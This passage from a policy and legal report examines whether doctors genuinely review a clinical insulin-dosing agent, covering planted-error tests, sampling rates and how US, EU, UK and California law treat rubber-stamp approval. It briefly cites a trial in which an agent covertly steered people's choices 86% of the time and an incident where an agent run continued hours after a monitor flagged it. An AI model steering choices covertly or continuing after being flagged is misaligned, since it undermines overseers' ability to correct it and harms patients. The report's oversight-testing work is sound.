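Some of the planted faults have to be in the agent's intermediate steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone and need to supervise it as it works. For example, a test that planted only odd-looking doses would not show whether anyone notices a failed search of the allergy database.

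AI companies face a larger version of this problem because they use agents for their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The combined count matters because a good result at one layer can hide a weak one at the next. If monitors flag 90 of 100 planted flaws and people act correctly on 72 of those, 28 of the 100 get through.

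Companies have tested their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. For major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as releasing a model, they suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many the decision makers reject. Agents can also steer people by how they present a choice. In a trial the report cites, people chose the option their agent covertly favoured 86% of the time. A plan-level test should therefore include slanted comparisons as well as plain mistakes.

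Response speed matters more for agents than for a single recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time until a monitor raises a flag, the time until a person looks at it, and the time until someone fixes the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised a flag after 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another 2.5 hours. Measuring only how quickly staff opened the alert would have missed those 2.5 hours. Delays can also grow suddenly when many flags arrive at once. A team that reviews 50 cases a week would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags.

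*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends a method that needs no planted flaws. For a random sample of an agent's work, the company records whether and how a person reviewed it, what defects were found, when they were found and how serious they were. The share of known defects that reviewers found gives a rough catch rate, which will usually be too high because it leaves out undiscovered defects.

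### Safety, surveillance and gaming

An error planted in a working clinic could hurt someone. Evans and colleagues reduced this risk by using invented names and identity numbers and blocking the planted cases from official reports. The radiologists had consented beforehand, and an ethics board had approved the study. An agent needs stronger protection because it is connected to other systems, and a fake insulin order could reach a real pharmacy. The clinic should therefore put the block outside the agent and test it before planting anything. Planted cases also take up time that real patients need, so the clinic should suspend them on very busy days, even though review is probably worst on those days and will go untested. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only if they do not impair operators' performance or affect individuals.

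Withholding the agent's output has its own risk, since the doctor may make a mistake that the agent would have prevented. The agent can still calculate a dose in the background and alert the doctor if it differs dangerously from the doctor's own. The clinic should never withhold outputs in urgent or unusually complex cases.

Staff may reasonably see this monitoring as surveillance. Someone reading a log of every click and pause could tell who is slow, tired or looking for another job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises privacy concerns about software that tracks how researchers spend their time. The clinic can limit the harm by telling doctors that it plants errors, though not when, and by reporting results for the whole team. It should use individual results only for feedback and training. Airports use individual scores to take screeners off duty, but they collect many more results per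 person than a clinic could.

Once a measure becomes a target, people have a reason to game it. Doctors can raise their override rate by making trivial changes, and lengthen their review time by leaving a window open. The share of planted errors they catch is harder to fake, but reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, as some airport screeners do, and look for those instead of real ones. The clinic can regularly change the types of errors it plants and compare the catch rate with the results of blinded audits. If doctors catch 90% of planted errors while auditors keep finding real ones in approved orders, the planted errors have become too easy to spot.

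Rare errors are still hard to measure, because seeded errors can show whether doctors would catch a tenfold overdose but not how often the agent proposes one. Planting many also makes the error less rare and may put doctors on their guard, so Evans and colleagues spread theirs over nine months. A clinic should accept that measuring rare, dangerous errors takes longer, and should report them separately so that good results on common, minor errors do not hide them.

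### Supervision by sampling

A low rate of individual review can be a deliberate choice rather than a sign of drift. A clinic with good evidence that the agent is reliable for a certain kind of order may decide openly that doctors will check a sample of those orders instead of each one. The clinic then needs to know how quickly sampling would reveal that the agent had become less reliable. The catch rate for single orders is the wrong measure in this case, because nobody intends to catch every error.

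Doctors who check only a small sample of an agent's orders can be slow to notice a rise in its error rate. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 orders a week and doctors check 20 of them. If its error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, there is a 36% chance that the week's sample contains no errors. With 100 checks, that chance is below 1%. The clinic can test this checking by adding a batch of faulty orders for fictitious patients to the pool the doctors sample from and timing how long they take to notice.

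It also has to update its description of the doctors' role. If its policy still states that a doctor approves every order, the change is drift, even if the sampling is sensible. Some rules may not allow sampling. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO's draft guidance requires a human to be involved in every decision about a person that is to count as more than automated, and does not accept ad hoc spot checks instead.

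## What the law can do when use departs from the label

Suppose the diabetes clinic finds that one doctor approved 995 of the agent's last 1,000 insulin orders unchanged, typically in about four seconds each. The doctor spent little more than an hour on orders that would have taken over four hours to review at even 15 seconds each. According to the label, a doctor reviews each order, but the agent probably set the dose for most of these patients.

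When a doctor habitually uses a device in a way that departs from its label, the device's legal status may not change. That status depends on the intended use, and the maker has not altered the software, the label or the advertising. Regulators can respond under device law only if the doctor's use is evidence of the maker's intent or shows that the product is unsafe. Data protection law offers another route, because it applies to how an organisation actually reaches a decision about a person.

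### Evidence of intent in the United States

The federal rule on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4 in the eCFR, protects makers of authorised devices because a maker's knowledge of how health professionals use a device is not enough by itself to show a new intended use. That knowledge still counts alongside other evidence, according to the law firm Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021). The FDA would have a stronger case against the agent's maker if the maker's trainers had shown doctors how to clear the queue without opening any records. An "approve all" button could also help the agency's case, because the rule lists a product's design as possible evidence. The FDA refused industry's request to consider only promotional claims, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long awaited intended use rule*.

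Previously, a maker who knew that customers would use a device for another purpose had to supply labelling for that purpose. The FDA proposed dropping this requirement in 2015 but kept it, in an arguably stronger form, in a 2017 version of the rule. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) describes the "firestorm" that followed. The 2021 rule removed the requirement.

The protection for makers covers only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, and those exempt from premarket notification, so it leaves out non-device CDS. If the agent only listed options (setting 1) and its maker knew that doctors always took the first one, the wording of the rule would not stop the FDA from relying on that knowledge alone. The agency would still have to show that the maker intended doctors to rely primarily on the list, and a maker that disclosed the basis for every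 option would have a good defence.

Whether skipping the review counts as a new use is also debatable. The agent still adjusts insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, so the disease, the patients and the treatment are the same. The FDA would have to argue that the doctor's review was part of the intended use, which is much easier if the maker's formal statement of the product's use includes the review than if only the manual mentions it.

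### When a changed use needs a new submission

The maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. Adding an "approve all" button could require a submission, and so could advertising the agent as safe to run without review. If a doctor stops reading orders, the maker does not have to file, because the duty depends on what the maker does.

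The FDA cannot simply require doctors to read orders before signing them. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a health professional's authority to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. State medical boards, hospitals and malpractice courts supervise how doctors practise. A board can discipline a doctor for signing orders unread, but it usually learns of the problem from a complaint about one patient.

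The Act leaves the FDA some power over foreseeable misuse. When it clears a device, the agency can require a warning on the label if an off-label use is reasonably likely and could cause harm. It can also restrict how a company sells or distributes a device. Both powers work best before the device is sold, but at that point nobody knows how doctors will use it.

### European duties that could reveal drift

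The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life. This must include clinical follow-up unless the manufacturer can justify leaving it out. One stated aim of the follow-up is to identify systematic misuse or off-label use and check that the intended purpose is still correct. This is the closest device law comes to a duty to look for autonomy drift. A manufacturer could meet it by tracking how long doctors spend on each order and how often they open the laboratory results.

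The regulation does not specify those measures, so a maker could also just send doctors a yearly questionnaire asking whether they review the agent's orders. Most doctors would probably say yes, so the notified body would have to insist on a better measure when it examined the follow-up plan.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, though for medical devices they start in August 2028 at the earliest. Under Article 26, a deployer, such as a clinic, must use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic that gives a doctor 60 orders to approve in one morning would struggle to show that it provides enough support.

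Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend the system and alert the maker and the authorities when using it *according to the instructions* may create a risk. A clinic whose use drifts from the instructions would breach its duty to follow them, but it would not necessarily have to report the breach. A separate duty to report serious incidents would apply only after something had gone badly wrong.

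Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including effective human oversight. If doctors at most clinics approve orders in four seconds, the maker has reason to doubt that its design allows such oversight, even if every order was correct.

### Who holds the data and who must report

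The maker and the clinic often hold different parts of the evidence on how often doctors catch the agent's errors, and neither can easily estimate that rate alone. If the agent runs on the maker's servers, the maker can see that a doctor approved a dose in four seconds. The clinic has the patient's record, which shows whether the dose was right and whether someone corrected it the next day. Article 72 of the EU AI Act refers to data that deployers may provide, but it does not give the maker a general right to demand patients' records.

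The table sets out who has to collect or report what.

| Duty | Who has it | What starts it | Could it reveal drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU clinical follow-up | Maker | Runs while the device is in use | Yes, if the plan measures review |
| EU serious incident report | Maker | Serious harm, or an incident that might have led to it | Only after a dangerous error |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Clinic | Runs while the system is in use | Yes, if the instructions say what to monitor |
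| AI Act, Article 72 | Maker | Runs while the system is in use | Yes, if clinics share data |
| US adverse event report | Maker, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Harm, or for makers also some malfunctions | Only after harm |

American reporting duties have large gaps. Hospitals have to report, but doctors' offices do not, so a diabetes clinic run as an ordinary practice may have no duty. Makers of non-device software have none under device law. When someone does report an overdose, they may describe it as a doctor's mistake and not mention the hundreds of orders the same doctor approved without reading.

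US law also gives makers an incentive not to study how doctors use their devices. Knowledge of actual use can count against them, and the law generally doesn't require them to measure how doctors review outputs, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to collect that data. The European duties make that advice much harder to follow. The FDA could do the same for a new type of device by requiring data on human review as a special control.

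Contracts can fill part of the gap sooner. The clinic and the maker could agree to exchange monthly counts of approvals, review times and later corrections without the clinic having to hand over patients' names.

### Token review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A change in insulin dose probably qualifies because it directly affects the patient's health.

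A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement has to be meaningful and that a token review does not count (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

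A Dutch appeal court applied this idea to Uber in 2023. The company said staff had been involved in decisions to remove drivers suspected of fraud, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates the EU's data protection authorities. Uber has appealed. The authority treated the decisions as fully automated, so the fine does not show the minimum human review the rule requires.

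If the clinic's decisions are solely automated, Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The clinic could use health data in such decisions only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient would generally also have the right to ask for a person to intervene and to contest the decision. A clinic that believed its doctor was making the decisions probably would not have arranged for any of this.

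### SCHUFA and the score that settles the outcome

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned as follows:

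1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. The score significantly affected OQ, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

A narrower reading would have left a gap. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have been the one deciding, and the bank would have been deciding but could not explain the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never objects. (Rijo notes that the European Commission has since tried to change that reading.)

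The judgment matters for drift because the court looked at how far the score determined the outcome, which is very close to de facto autonomy. A company that supplies risk scores to hospitals could become responsible for an automated decision without changing the software or the label, because of how the hospitals use its scores.

The comparison has limits. SCHUFA was a separate organisation that produced scores under its own responsibility and sent them to banks. If the clinic runs the agent itself and the maker only processes data on the clinic's instructions, the clinic is responsible for the decision and the question is whether its doctor's review was real. The court also set no percentage for "draws strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, so the judgment gives little guidance on how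 to prove that a decision draws strongly on a score.

Patients could discover some departures from the label themselves. Under the GDPR, they can ask whether an automated decision was made about them and, if so, for meaningful information about the logic involved. According to Rijo, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. To answer honestly, the clinic would first have to find out whether its doctor had reviewed the order.

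### The UK's meaningful human involvement test

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* addresses token review by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under the Act, an organisation can now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs the person and allows them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But the old approach still largely applies to sensitive data, including health data. The clinic would need the patient's explicit consent. Without it, the decision would have to be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and in either case meet a condition of substantial public interest.

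The Act does not define meaningful involvement, though ministers can make regulations stating that particular cases do or do not qualify. In draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, proposes that the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome. These criteria apply to every decision, so careful review of five rejected orders would not count as meaningful involvement in 995 approvals. The organisation should also record how the person was involved.

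The guidance was still unfinished in mid-November 2026, when the ICO described it as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It is meant to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May, the ICO reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### California's rules on automated decision technology

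California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision making in significant decisions, including those about healthcare services. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A new Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect the same day, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

Technology substantially replaces a human decision if a business uses its output "without human involvement", according to the definition quoted in the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. Another firm, Kegler Brown, explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and must analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the result. These requirements are more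 specific than the UK statute. A doctor who never opens the laboratory results has analysed only the output, and so does not meet them even with full authority to reject it.

If the rules apply, the business generally has to notify people before using the technology, explain how it works on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulator narrowed the definition after industry objected that earlier drafts might cover spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. A business now falls outside these rules if its human review is genuine.

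The rules will apply to few hospitals. California's privacy act generally does not cover nonprofit organisations or government agencies, according to its regulator, the CPPA. It also exempts most patient information that medical privacy laws already protect. The test is therefore more likely to affect employers and lenders than the diabetes clinic.

### How each law would treat the doctor

The table compares how these laws would probably treat the doctor who approved 995 of 1,000 orders in about four seconds each, assuming California's rules apply to the clinic.

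| Law | What it tests | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | The maker's intent | No change of status without further evidence against the maker |
| EU device law | The purpose the maker states | Same risk class, but the maker should notice the misuse |
| AI Act, once it applies | Whether the clinic follows the instructions and supports oversight | The clinic is probably in breach |
| GDPR | Whether the doctor really influenced the result | Most decisions are solely automated |
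| UK law | Whether the doctor was meaningfully involved in each decision | Most decisions are solely automated |
| California's rules | Whether the doctor analysed the output and other relevant information | The agent substantially replaces the doctor's decision |

The approval rate alone would not produce these results. A doctor who spent two minutes on each order and found that 995 were right would pass all three privacy tests. The four seconds are much stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

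The burden of proof could therefore decide the case. The FDA would have to show what the maker intended. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must be able to show that it complies. The UK regulator took a similar view in 2019, before the new Act, saying that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A clinic that recorded only a signature and a time would have little evidence that its reviewers had assessed the outputs.

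A finding under privacy law would not change the agent's device class, so the clinic could be making unlawful automated decisions with a product that device regulators still regard as decision support. A breach would also not mean that the doses were wrong, because the privacy tests protect a person's right to human judgement and do not measure accuracy.

### Possible responses

The easiest response is to change the label. More specific instructions could help, such as a maximum number of orders per hour or a list of results the doctor must open. They would also give the clinic something definite to monitor under Article 26. Repeating that doctors must review each order would achieve little, because the label already includes that instruction.

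Design changes are likely to work better because they do not depend on anyone rereading the manual. The maker could remove the "approve all" button, show the key test results beside each dose and stop adding orders once the queue reaches a limit. Making doctors wait, say, 15 seconds before they can approve an order would be a poor substitute, since they can wait without reviewing it.

The maker could instead seek a new authorisation for the agent as an autonomous system. It would then have to show that the agent is safe when nobody checks its orders, as the maker of IDx-DR did for its reading of photographs. This would not necessarily put the agent in a higher risk class in the United States, though it could in Europe. If the evidence is good, authorisation would make the label accurate and free doctors from approving orders as a formality. If the evidence is poor, patients have been relying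 on a check that doctors were not doing.

Authorising the agent as a device would leave the privacy question open and could make it harder to resolve. A European clinic that openly let the agent decide could no longer argue that its doctor was involved, so it would need explicit consent or a suitable law before using it.

The fastest response is to limit use. Without a regulator's permission, the clinic can return the agent to setting 2 or restrict it to small changes for stable patients. Device authorities can restrict or withdraw a product that poses an unacceptable risk, and European data protection authorities can order an organisation to stop processing data unlawfully. These powers are better suited to serious cases, because a sudden ban could leave patients waiting for doses that an overworked clinic has no staff to set.

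### Whether makers should answer for their users

The main objection to reclassification is that it punishes makers for conduct they cannot control. The agent's maker does not hire the clinic's doctors, set their hours or watch them work. It could design its product carefully, describe it truthfully and still lose its market because some customers were careless. Sidley also complains that the 2021 rule on intended use makes it hard for a company to tell how much evidence, on top of its own knowledge, would count against it.

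The reply is that design shapes users' conduct, because the maker decides how easy it is to approve an order, reject it or check its basis. US law already accepts part of this argument. In a passage quoted in Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), the FDA says that considering a product's design is its "longstanding and current policy". The AI Act goes further by requiring makers of high-risk systems to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Given decades of research on automation bias, it is hard to argue that makers could not foresee users approving orders without reading them.

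The reply doesn't justify blaming the maker every time. Cigna chose its own review process, so no outside software company could have been responsible for how its doctors signed denials. Comparing customers would help show whether a problem comes from the product's design or from how a customer uses it. If doctors at 34 of 40 clinics approve the agent's orders in a few seconds, the design is a likely cause, and the maker should have to change it or seek authorisation for autonomous use. If this happens at only two clinics, regulators should look first at how those two are run. This comparison requires data from many clinics, which is another reason to require monitoring of human review.

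If a maker advertises that one doctor can supervise 2,000 insulin orders in an hour, the doctor has 1.8 seconds for each. Nobody can review a dose in that time, so the FDA could treat the advertisement as evidence that the maker never intended a real review.
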